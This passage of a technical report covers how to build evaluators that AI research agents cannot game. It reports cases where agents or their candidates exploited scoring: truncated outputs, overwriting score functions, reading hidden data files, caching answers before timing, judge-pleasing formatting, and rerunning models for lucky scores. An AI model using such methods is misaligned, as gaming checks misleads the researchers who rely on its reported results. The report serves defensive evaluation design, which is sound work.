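The winner was also slightly more prone to refuse than the untrained model. The check rejected a candidate only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its rating lay above 1.024, and the winner's interval began at exactly 1.024. For the larger model, the limit was 1.005 and the winner's interval began at 1.004. The designers had wanted no increase in refusals, but the search selected models whose refusals had increased by about as much as the check allowed. Larger samples would narrow the intervals, so the check would reject smaller increases.

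### How a tolerance becomes part of the objective

The same thing happens in mathematics, where we can calculate exactly how much the slack adds to the score. A popular test problem for research agents is to place 26 circles of any size in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) reported in *EurekAgent* that a system running Claude Code with the open model GLM-5.1 raised the record from 2.635986 to 2.635999 for under $11.

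Computers round numbers, so circles that should just touch can appear to overlap very slightly. The evaluator therefore accepted overlaps of up to 0.000001 and let circles stick out of the square by the same amount. Xin and colleagues disclose this and compare their result only with an earlier one under the same tolerance. The following calculation of how much the tolerance can add to the score is this report's own.

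Call the tolerance *t*, and let *S* be the largest possible sum when no overlap is allowed. Take any arrangement that the evaluator accepts and reduce every radius by *t*/2. Two circles that overlapped by at most *t* now do not overlap, and a circle that stuck out by at most *t* now sticks out by at most *t*/2. All the circles therefore fit in a square with sides of 1 + *t*. Shrinking the whole picture by a factor of 1 + *t* gives a strictly valid arrangement, whose sum cannot exceed *S*:

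$$\frac{\text{sum} - 26\,t/2}{1+t} \le S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{sum} \le S + S\,t + \frac{26\,t}{2}$$

An agent can reach the limit by enlarging the best strict arrangement by a factor of 1 + *t*, centring it on the square and adding *t*/2 to each radius. The evaluator will accept the result.

The best known value for *S* is 2.635983085, from an arrangement that Agarwal (2026) checked with zero tolerance in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*. The rules become 429 inequalities, four for each circle to keep it inside the square and one for each of the 325 pairs to keep them from overlapping. A short program tests each one with exact fractions, so there is no rounding error. With this *S* and *t* = 0.000001, the tolerance is worth 0.0000026 + 0.0000130, or about 0.0000156.

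| Arrangement | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| Best known with no tolerance | 2.6359831 |
| Earlier record, with tolerance | 2.635986 |
| EurekAgent, with tolerance | 2.635999 |
| Best known with no tolerance, plus the full allowance | 2.6359987 |

The last value rounds to 2.635999, which matches EurekAgent's record to the last published digit. Anyone could get that result by taking the best known strict arrangement and using up the tolerance. EurekAgent could still have made a real improvement of less than a millionth, too small to show in the six published decimals, and Agarwal's exact check could settle whether it did. A much better strict arrangement may exist, since Agarwal proved only that the sum can't exceed 2.7169.

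Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), who held the earlier record, had already pointed out in *ThetaEvolve* that a tolerance creates a slightly different optimisation problem. They shrank their circles until the arrangement was strictly valid and reported a value of 2.63598308, which matches the best known value in every digit they gave. Their system had therefore already reached the best known answer to the original problem, and the newer system's published score is not evidence of a better one.

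A designer can avoid this by checking constraints exactly, as Agarwal did, or by having the evaluator repair each candidate and score the repaired version. If a tolerance is unavoidable, its total effect should be smaller than the smallest improvement anyone will report. Here a tolerance of one part in a trillion would have added less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

### Aims without a metric

In circle packing, a larger valid sum is better by definition, but a designer has no such number for judging whether a research paper has answered its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of aim, using the questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect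 when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use and additional computing power. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

| Reviewers' scores | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
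| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The reviewers praised the literature reviews and the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble. They found the opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and a few minor results interested them. They objected mainly to the agents' judgement. The agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them too early and drew conclusions the evidence could not support. After a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside the tabular model, one agent concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

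Part of this may be due to the objective. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, may have pushed one of them towards a paper about a negative result. A script could also have checked some of the requirements, such as the nine-page limit. Both papers exceeded it, which would have disqualified them at the conference. The designers enforced 48 hours of exploration before writing, but another agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agent working on personas settled on a method after five hours.

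Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. A repeat of the tabular question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

The obvious substitute for a metric is a model that grades the work. The agents had one, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human reviewers but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the experts'. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether it would have rated a good one higher. The agents could also consult outside AI reviewers. The most lenient of these recommended accepting early drafts,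 and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. A designer who uses several judges should decide in advance how to combine their verdicts, as with benchmarks.

Other studies have the same difficulty. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but low on novelty, and nobody had compared their judgments with human decisions. Human judges can be wrong too, especially when they see only a proposal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites experiments in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the advantage disappeared once experts carried out the ideas.

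A model judge can steer a search towards the quality it rates, which may not be the one the designer needs. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which an agent could train a model only if a judge rated the method surprising enough. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the safety audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

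A person has to judge the work when its value depends on whether the question was worth asking or whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Expert review is slow and expensive. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed days of review by an expert in its exact question. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, spending one hour on each of the 150 or so methods in a single run would cost about $22,500, while five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use. Experts' verdicts are also inexact. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

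For most runs, the practical choice is to screen every candidate with a metric or a model judge and have people review the finalists. If a model judge does the screening, people should first grade a sample that includes both good and bad work, so that the designer can estimate how often the judge rejects good work and how often it passes bad work.

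## Building an evaluator the agent cannot influence

A metric can screen candidates only if a candidate's score depends solely on its quality. Autoresearch relies on an instruction to protect its scoring function. More recent systems run the evaluator as a separate service that the agent can send candidates to but cannot open.

### The evaluator as a service

An evaluation takes four steps:

1. The agent submits a candidate, usually a file of code.
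2. A separate process runs the candidate without network access or private data.
3. Another process, which the candidate never enters, checks the output and computes the score.
4. The service returns the score and whatever other feedback the designer permits.

EurekAgent, the system that packed the 26 circles, uses this kind of service. Each run takes place in a Docker container, an isolated environment where programs can access only chosen files. Xin and colleagues keep the evaluator and any test data outside the container. The agent can submit a candidate and read its official score, but it cannot inspect the scoring code. The system writes the scores to result files that the agent cannot change.

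*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent directs the whole search and a server holds a database of past attempts. When the agent submits a candidate, the server fetches the file itself and runs a copy in a second container with no network access. The server downloads the hidden evaluation data before any candidate exists and stores it where no agent can see it.

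| Boundary | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the evaluator | The agent edits the scoring code or reads answers from it |
| The candidate has no network access | The candidate downloads a known solution or sends data out |
| The candidate has no private data | The candidate looks up answers instead of working them out |
| A separate process computes the score | The candidate changes the scoring functions or reports its own score |
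| Only permitted feedback returns | Hidden data reaches the agent through printed text or error messages |
| Only the system writes result files | The agent rewrites its own record |
| One agent at a time holds each graphics processor | Other jobs slow down a candidate during timing |

These boundaries make debugging harder, because an agent that gets back only a number may not learn why its program crashed. In AgentDiscover, the agent's own container holds the problem's public files, so it can experiment there before submitting.

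### Defects in published evaluators

Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested AgentDiscover on tasks from earlier research and found serious defects in several of the evaluators. They did not audit every evaluator, so we cannot tell from their findings how common such defects are. They sorted the defects into three classes and repaired each one.

The first class is incomplete checking of the output. In a signal-processing task, candidates must remove noise from a signal. The score rewards smoothness and correlation with the clean original, but the evaluator does not check the output's length. AgentDiscover's best candidate returned only two samples and scored 0.9259. Any two rising points correlate perfectly with any other two rising points, and a line between two points cannot change direction, so the output looked accurate and smooth.

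A task called LLM-SQL had a similar gap. Candidates reorder a table so that a language model reading it row by row can reuse earlier computation whenever a row begins like the one before. One candidate discarded the table and returned the same long row repeatedly. Every row after the first matched perfectly, and the candidate scored 0.994, against 0.737 for the best valid reordering. An evaluator can close this gap by checking the output's shape, contents and completeness against the original task data before computing any score. For LLM-SQL, that means confirming that every input row is still there.

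In several tasks, candidates could interfere with the scoring because their code ran in the same process, and Python code can replace functions that other code in its process uses. A candidate that replaced the correlation function received a score of 200 million, and the evaluator also accepted a score that a candidate had printed. The problem was less obvious in LLM-SQL, where results came back as a pickle file, a Python format that can run code when another program opens it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues now run the candidate separately, accept only data of the expected types, and compute the score in a process that runs no candidate code. A score of 200 million is obviously wrong, but a 2% gain from the same defect could easily pass for a real improvement.

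Private data leaked in EPLB, a task about spreading work evenly across processors. The evaluator scores each plan on the next recorded workload, which the submitted program is supposed to predict. The agent could not open the file of workloads, but the programs it submitted could. Programs that read the file raised their balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. A filter for suspicious keywords did not stop them, because a program can assemble a file's path from pieces.

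The workloads also leaked through printed output. The evaluator returned whatever a candidate printed, and it replayed the same workloads in the same order every time. Some candidates printed their inputs, and later ones contained hard-coded answers. This raised the task's overall score from a best legitimate value of 0.153 to 0.201. The gain is almost twice the gap between the best and worst of the five search systems that Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared on this task, so a gain of this size could easily reverse a ranking.

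To stop both leaks, Farahbakhsh and colleagues replaced the private data with an empty folder while candidates ran, and withheld printed output and error messages from the agent. The failure reports in the Quran study printed the correct verses, so they would have had to be withheld too. Even a score alone reveals a little about the hidden data each time the agent receives one.

### Timing a GPU kernel

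A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Agents often work on kernels because faster ones make AI models cheaper to run. The evaluator compares a kernel's output with a reference program's output and then times the kernel. The score can be meaningless even when both steps work exactly as written.

*The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* is a first-hand account of such a case from 2026 by Twinkle, an AI agent. Twinkle worked on an entry for a competition run by GPU MODE, a community of kernel programmers. The task was eigendecomposition, a standard matrix calculation. The entry came first with an average time of 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 milliseconds for second place. Twinkle's best version that did the calculation during the timed call took 29.9 milliseconds.

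The evaluator generated its matrices once, ran the entry on copies of them to check the answers, and then timed the entry on the same matrices. The entry stored its answers during the check and returned them during the timing, so every answer was correct but the timer measured a lookup. The entry later disappeared from the ranking.

Twinkle proposes giving every timed call an input the program has not seen before, and not reusing that input in any later call. Keeping the inputs secret is not enough, because the program can store its answer for a secret matrix and return it if the same matrix appears again. A warning sign that is easier to check for is a first call that takes much longer than later ones. Storing answers would be a legitimate optimisation in a service where users often repeat the same query, so the designer has to decide whether the score should represent performance on new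 or repeated inputs. If both matter, the evaluator can report a separate time for each.

GPU MODE (2026) documented a different timing failure in a competition for kernels that use four-bit numbers. The evaluator timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. An agent's entry did the work of all 15 calls in one launch, so it incurred the start-up overhead only once. In one test case, a normal call took 18.75 microseconds. The combined launch took 72.51 microseconds, so the evaluator reported 4.83 per call, an apparent speed-up of 3.88 times. The entry did all the required work, but the competition was supposed to measure single calls. Supplying one input at a time and timing each call separately would prevent entries from combining calls.

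*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel problems, includes protections against many such failures. Some address cheating, and others address ordinary measurement error. The paper reports that 14.5% of submissions from the team's own optimising agents were flagged for reward hacking.

| What can go wrong | The repair |
|---|---|
| A kernel returns a stored answer | Use random inputs in several correctness trials, and a new memory address for each timed call |
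| Work runs where the timer does not measure it | Count active threads, forbid parallel streams of work, and wait for all work to finish |
| A kernel returns a placeholder and computes the result only when checked | Accept only finished results |
| A kernel replaces the timing function | Compare the function's memory address before and after the run |
| A kernel calculates with less precision than the task requires | Tighten the numerical tolerance |
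| Data left in the processor's cache speeds up the next call | Clear the cache before every timed call |
| The processor's clock speed changes | Lock the clock |
| One submission affects the next | Run each in its own process |

Copying an input to a new address might not have stopped Twinkle's entry, because the entry recognised a matrix by sampling its numbers. Lin and colleagues rely on a language model to find this kind of caching in the source code. Generating fresh numbers is a more dependable defence, because it makes a stored answer useless however well the code hides the caching. The protections also have drawbacks. The ban on parallel streams, for example, rules out some legitimate optimisations.

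The same benchmark includes an estimate of the shortest time the hardware could need:

$$T_{\text{min}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

Lin and colleagues inspect any kernel that beats this limit but do not automatically reject it. They calculate the limit from the sizes of the inputs, not their values, so a kernel can legitimately beat it when the values have a structure that saves work. In the eigendecomposition task, one group of matrices had nearly all its eigenvalues close to 1 or −1. A specialised method solved these in about 8.4 milliseconds, while a general one took well over 100.

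A reported time can be false even when it is above the limit. The largest batch in that competition contained 640 matrices of 512 by 512 numbers. Reading them and writing the results moves about 1.34 gigabytes, which takes 0.17 milliseconds at the processor's bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. The 1.2-millisecond entry would therefore probably have passed a limit based on memory traffic alone. The arithmetic part of the limit is harder to set for this task because the number of operations depends on the method.

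A kernel can also be fast and correct on every test input but unsafe on others. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a kernel uses memory and parallel threads safely. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve kernels over eight rounds. When each run kept the fastest kernel that passed the numerical test, only 12 of 77 runs ended with a kernel the tool could verify. A kernel that fails verification doesn't necessarily have a bug, but some of these clearly did. One was 6.4 times as fast as the reference, but a number inside it would overflow at a batch size of about 134 million. The designer should state the batch sizes the kernel will be used with as a constraint, because they determine whether such an overflow matters.

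### Testing the evaluator before a run

EurekAgent begins with a preparation session in which an agent tries out the evaluation service and can ask a person for help if something is broken. This shows that the service runs, but not that its scores make sense. A designer can check the scores by submitting five test cases whose correct results are known in advance.

| Submission | Proper result | What another result means |
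|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Rejection or the lowest score | The evaluator is reading an answer from somewhere else |
| The known correct answer | The best possible score, or close to it | The metric rewards something other than correctness |
| A malformed output, such as one that is too short | Rejection before scoring | The output checks are incomplete |
| A trivial solution, such as a constant | A low score | The task is too easy, or the metric has a shortcut |
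| The same candidate many times | The same score, within a small range | The score is noisy, or something carries over between evaluations |

Testing the evaluator with an empty submission would have exposed a defect in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel tasks. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists kernels that did no work and still passed because the evaluator read their output from memory that still held the reference program's correct answer.

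A deeper problem with the signal-processing task is that an overly smooth output can score higher than the correct answer. The exact clean signal scores only 0.727 because the metric penalises the signal's own oscillations. The table shows the best scores before and after Farahbakhsh and colleagues enforced the output length.

| System | Original evaluator | Length enforced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.6420 | 0.7286 |
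| EvoX | 0.7306 | 0.7288 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.8171 | 0.7635 |
| CORAL | 0.8229 | 0.7790 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |

With the length enforced, all five systems scored higher than the clean signal itself. A higher score on this task therefore does not necessarily mean a better reconstruction, and AgentDiscover's lead may come only from smoothing more effectively. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the metric so that their scores would be comparable with earlier work. A new task has no earlier scores to match, so its designer can choose a measure on which no output can beat the clean signal, such as the average squared distance from it.

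When there is no exact answer, a published method with a known score can take its place. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built the research tasks in *ResearchGym* from five published papers by removing each paper's main method from its code. To check their setup, they put the methods back and confirmed that the scores were close to the published ones.

Repeated submissions expose both faults and noise. Wafer, a company that uses agents to write kernels, describes in its *Case Study* (2026) a KernelBench kernel that seemed to be 104 times as fast as the reference but was reading meaningless data from memory. The kernel passed every check until Wafer added a test that the output stays the same between runs.

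Xin and colleagues compared kernels for another GPU MODE task by timing each one in ten rounds and shuffling the order every time. EurekAgent's best two kernels had median times of 2,005.0 and 2,007.0 microseconds, but their averages were 2,014.2 and 2,013.5, which reverses the order. The difference between them is therefore too small to matter, while their lead of about 4% over the best human entry is much larger than this noise. A loop that keeps every apparent gain will accumulate edits that only looked better by chance, so it should require a minimum improvement based on this kind of measurement.

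The five submissions test for simple mistakes, and it is useful to add known cheats to them. KernelBench now includes tests that run past examples of reward hacking through the evaluator and check that it catches them. *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, from the same Stanford lab, describes a system that tests its evaluators with correct, broken and deliberately deceptive examples. The system counts the bad examples that pass and the good ones that fail.

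Agents can also look for defects that nobody has seen yet. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to pass 1,968 benchmark tasks without solving them, and the models found a way in 323, or 16%. To repair such evaluators, Zhong and colleagues used a loop of three agents. One attacks the evaluator, another repairs the defect, and a third solves the task honestly to check that the repaired evaluator still accepts a good solution. The loop ends when the attacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

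The loop cut the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. Much of the difference is probably because all the KernelBench tasks in the experiment share one evaluator, so a single repair protects every task.

The honest solver matters because a repair can easily be too strict. To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked each repair with the reference solution instead of an agent. One repair blocked a legitimate way of loading custom GPU code, and the check missed the problem because the reference solution did not use that method. A good test set therefore needs several honest solutions that work in different ways.

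### Programs, simulators and model judges

The choice of evaluator affects what each score costs, how much it varies and how a candidate might game it.

| Evaluator | Cost | Noise | Exposure to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the real output | Low for a simple check, high if it must train a model | None for exact checks, some for timing and training | Missing checks and weak isolation, which the designer can usually repair |
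| Simulator | Often lower than testing the real system | Often none, if the simulation has no random element | Differences between the simulation and the real system |
| Model judge | At least one model call per candidate | Verdicts can change with wording, format or repetition | Style and persuasion, which are hard to rule out completely |

In Anthropic's kernel-building task, candidates speed up a program for a simulated processor and are scored by the number of clock cycles it takes. Heat and other jobs cannot affect the count, so it avoids the noise of timing real hardware. AgentDiscover reached 960 cycles in one run and 1,010 in another, and the difference came from the search, not the measurement. But the count is useful only to the extent that the simulated processor resembles a real one. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists DuoDiscover, which handles this risk by searching with substitute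 evaluators that need little compute and testing them against the true objective.

An agent scored by a model judge can raise its score without doing better work or breaking any rule. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a language model that seemed to become much better at factual questions after about 400 steps of training. A crude text search exposed the problem by showing that only 6.7% of the answers that the judge, GPT-4o, marked as correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and bold text, which made the judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. The problem did not return after the researchers switched to a simpler judge for training. Although this happened during training, a research loop that keeps whatever the judge prefers could select for the same habits.

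In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues used the evaluation scripts from the original papers instead of model judges. They argue that superficial novelty can fool a judge and that judges' ratings poorly predict how well an idea works when someone carries it out. They still used a model after each run to look for cheating in the logs, and tested that model by planting known cheats.

A judge is safer when it can only reject candidates, not raise their scores. The agent then gains nothing from impressing the judge beyond passing, and the program still picks the best valid candidate. Lin and colleagues use a judge this way to read the source code of every kernel.

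The judge's findings can also improve the checks that need less compute. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a system for live kernel competitions that combines experts' rules, a cautious hardware limit and a model judge. When the judge finds a new cheat with high confidence, the system turns it into a fixed rule that takes almost no compute to run and that a person can inspect. Across three competitions, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after the system went live. However, participants may have changed their behaviour for other reasons in the same 32 days, and the count excludes undetected cheats.

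## Held-out data and how often it can be used

Even when no agent can tamper with the evaluator, the winning candidate's score is usually partly due to luck. Measuring how much requires data that wasn't used to select the candidate. Such data is scarce, and a loop that runs a hundred experiments a night can use it up quickly.

### Dividing the data

The simplest safe design has a training set, a search set and a final held-out set that the designer uses once, after the search ends.

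*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that adds a fourth set. Up to eight agents improve a shared pool of programs. The team tested them on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Before each search, the team split the labelled data at random and kept the same split for every candidate and every run.

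| Set | Source | What the agents see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% of the labelled data | Everything | Training candidates |
| Search | 10% | Only a score for each candidate | Deciding which candidates to build on |
| Selection | 10% | Nothing | Picking the winner after the search |
| Test | The competition's own test data | Nothing | Measuring the winner |

The search process favours candidates that happen to suit the search set, so a separate selection set is needed to choose among them. Picking the highest score on the selection set also favours lucky candidates, so only the test score is a fair estimate of the winner's quality.

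The team measured results by percentile rank, which is 100 for first place on a competition's leaderboard and 0 for last. In earlier systems, agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. When the team made AIRA2 work that way, its average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of searching did not improve it. With the fixed split and outside scoring, its average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72.

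Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this kind of stagnation to noisy evaluation, whereas other researchers had blamed overfitting, in which a search adapts to the quirks of its data. When agents drew their own splits, some candidates won because their split was easy, and some had bugs that gave them perfect scores regardless of the data. Two results support this explanation: picking the winner by its search score did almost as well as using the selection set, and test performance kept rising throughout the run. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the fixed split, the hidden labels and the outside evaluator. The team warns that overfitting may still appear once agents have more computing power.

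### Keeping near-duplicates on one side

A random split works when the examples are unrelated. If two recordings of one speaker, or two wordings of one question, land on different sides, a candidate can do well on the held-out set by recognising what it has already seen. Designers can prevent this in four steps:

1. Decide what will be new when someone uses the result, such as a new person, a later date or a different source.
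2. Group the examples that share that property.
3. Put each whole group on one side of the split.
4. Search for near-duplicates across the two sides, and merge any groups that contain them.

Shin split the economic forecasts by time, because a forecasting method has to work in later years. Splitting by source tests whether a result depends on how one team collected its data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained models on two datasets to judge chat responses and took part of the test data from two others. Chen and colleagues held out whole groups of examples. They tested power seeking on text-adventure games that were not in the agents' benchmarks, and they reserved the questions about one law, the EU's GDPR, to test privacy.

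Duplicates can be hard to spot. *Auto Research for Materials* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) let agents add outside data when training models to predict material properties. It checked for overlap by reducing every chemical formula to its simplest form, so that Fe₄O₆ and Fe₂O₃ would count as the same composition.

Even a careful split cannot expose a shortcut that also works on the held-out data. On the mathematics task in the Anthropic study, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. Methods that exploited patterns like this also did well on test data that the team had deliberately made different.

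### The best of 150 equal candidates

Suppose 150 training methods are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.02, as it would for a model that gets 80% of questions right on a 400-question test. If the errors are normally distributed, the number of methods determines how many standard errors too high the best score is expected to be.

| Equal candidates | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 0.02 |
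|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.08 |

The best of 150 candidates therefore appears to gain about 0.05 even when none has improved. This false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, so most of it comes from the early ones. Cutting a search from 1,000 candidates to ten only halves the false gain.

Real candidates differ in quality. If their true quality varies as much as the random error does, the best of 150 will score about 0.075 above the average, and half of that lead will reflect higher true quality. The bias is also smaller when all candidates answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises every score without favouring any candidate.

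The winning methods in the alignment study were selected from about 150 scored attempts per problem, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their scores upwards. By a rough calculation, a typical set of 200 examples would give the fraction of the gap closed a standard error of about 0.07 on the hallucination benchmark with a baseline of 0.577. If all five hallucination benchmarks were like that one, the combined score would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 0.09 too high by luck. The winner closed 40% of the gap, so this kind of luck can explain only a minor part of its gain.

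A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. Repeating the training with four different seeds and averaging the results halves the error due to those choices. It does not reduce the error from having a small test, because every repeat uses the same questions, so the designer needs more questions to reduce that error.

The designer can remove the selection bias by freezing the winning method, training it again with new seeds and scoring it on new data. The new score still has a random error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The bias returns if the designer re-tests ten finalists and reports the best, which is why AIRA2 needed a test set as well as a selection set.

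Agents also exploit luck deliberately. In the alignment study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 the agent ran the same model again, hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An evaluator can remove the incentive by averaging the scores of identical candidates instead of keeping the highest.

### What each returned score costs

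The candidates discussed so far could all have been created before any of them was scored. An agent uses each score to decide what to submit next, which does more damage to a held-out set.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a competitor who knows nothing about the task can score above chance on held-out data by using it repeatedly. The competitor submits random guesses for a hidden list of yes-or-no labels, and about half of the submissions score slightly above 50% by chance. The competitor then combines these submissions by taking their most common answer for each label. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answer should score about 61%, but on new data it would still be right half the time.

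Even an honest analyst can overfit a holdout set by reusing it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated random data with 10,000 variables, none of them related to the label. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and the holdout, built a model from 500 of them, and tested it on the same holdout. The model scored over 63%, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst had used the holdout only twice, first to check the variables and then to check the model.

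The cost of feedback can be calculated. For one candidate chosen in advance, a standard inequality limits the chance that its score on *n* examples is wrong by more than *τ*. If the agent has already received *b* bits of information about those examples, it could have arrived at any of up to 2^*b* different candidates, and the limit grows by that factor:

$$\Pr(\text{error} > \tau) \le 2^{b} \cdot 2e^{-2\tau^{2}n}$$

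A designer needs about 740 held-out examples to be 95% sure that a single score is within 0.05 of the true value. Each bit of earlier feedback from the same holdout adds about 139 examples to that requirement. A score with three decimal places can carry ten bits, so after 100 such scores the same guarantee requires about 139,000 examples. This is a worst case, and ordinary research does much less harm, but it shows why a holdout becomes less reliable with reuse and why reporting coarser scores allows it to be used more often.

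*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy. Researchers can adjust the statistics to account for how they selected a result, use separate data for selection and measurement, or limit what repeated queries reveal. The best-known methods for the last are the Ladder and the reusable holdout.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. It works with a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better:

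1. Score the new candidate on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the best released score by more than a fixed step, release its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, return the old best score again.

With a step of 0.05, the best score can improve only about 20 times, however many candidates the agent submits. From every other submission, the agent learns only that the candidate was not clearly better, which reveals very little about the held-out data.

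The guarantee is that the released score stays close to the true score of the best candidate so far. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden examples, the error is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

When a leaderboard reports every score, by contrast, the error can grow in proportion to the square root of *k*/*n*. Under Blum and Hardt's full formula for their method, a designer needs about 50,000 hidden examples to be 95% sure of an error below 0.10 after 1,000 submissions, with a step of 0.05. Allowing 10,000 submissions raises this only to about 61,000, so thousands of submissions are not the obstacle. Most research loops have far too little data for the guarantee to apply. The Quran study, for example, had 258 recordings in total.

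A more practical version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, releasing a score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two candidates. It has no proven guarantee, but its scores were only slightly biased when Blum and Hardt attacked it with random submissions. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort an honest contest.

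The guarantee rests on assumptions that a designer has to check:

- The hidden examples are independent draws from the same population as future data. A split by time or source can violate this.
- The agent learns about the hidden examples only through the released scores.
- All the agents share one Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so nine agents with a Ladder each would need about nine times as much.
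- The designer needs an accurate score only for the best candidate. As *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains, this is a weaker requirement than an accurate score for every submission.

Agents can work with this little feedback. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) ran Claude-based agents on eight datasets and told them only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On the classification tasks, the scores had valid error margins narrow enough to separate the best models from earlier ones. The same agents could be steered into overfitting when they had the validation data itself.

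### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues took a different approach with an algorithm called Thresholdout. It treats the holdout as a check on scores that the agent already has:

1. Compare the candidate's score on the training data with its score on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, return the holdout score with some random noise added, and deduct one unit from a fixed budget.
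4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, an idea taken from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual record. If no single example has much influence on the answers, the agent cannot adapt its candidates to individual examples. The number of accurate answers can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of large differences stays below roughly the square of that size.

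In the random-data experiment, Thresholdout reported the useless model's accuracy to within the threshold of 0.04. When the data included 20 variables that did predict the label, the analyst still found a good model. However, the experiments used a holdout of 10,000 examples and settings looser than the proof requires. Thresholdout's theorem requires far more data than the Ladder's. For 1,000 queries, an error below 0.10, 95% confidence and a budget of ten large differences, it requires about 17 million examples.

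Another problem with research agents is that almost every candidate would use up a unit of the budget, because many neural networks score much better on their training data than on anything else. The theorem also holds if another estimate replaces the training score, so a designer could use the score on the search set instead. The agent could then search freely, and the holdout would reveal only when a search score had stopped being trustworthy. This would suit a long run better than the original version, but the theorem would require just as much data.

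### Nine agents with unlimited submissions

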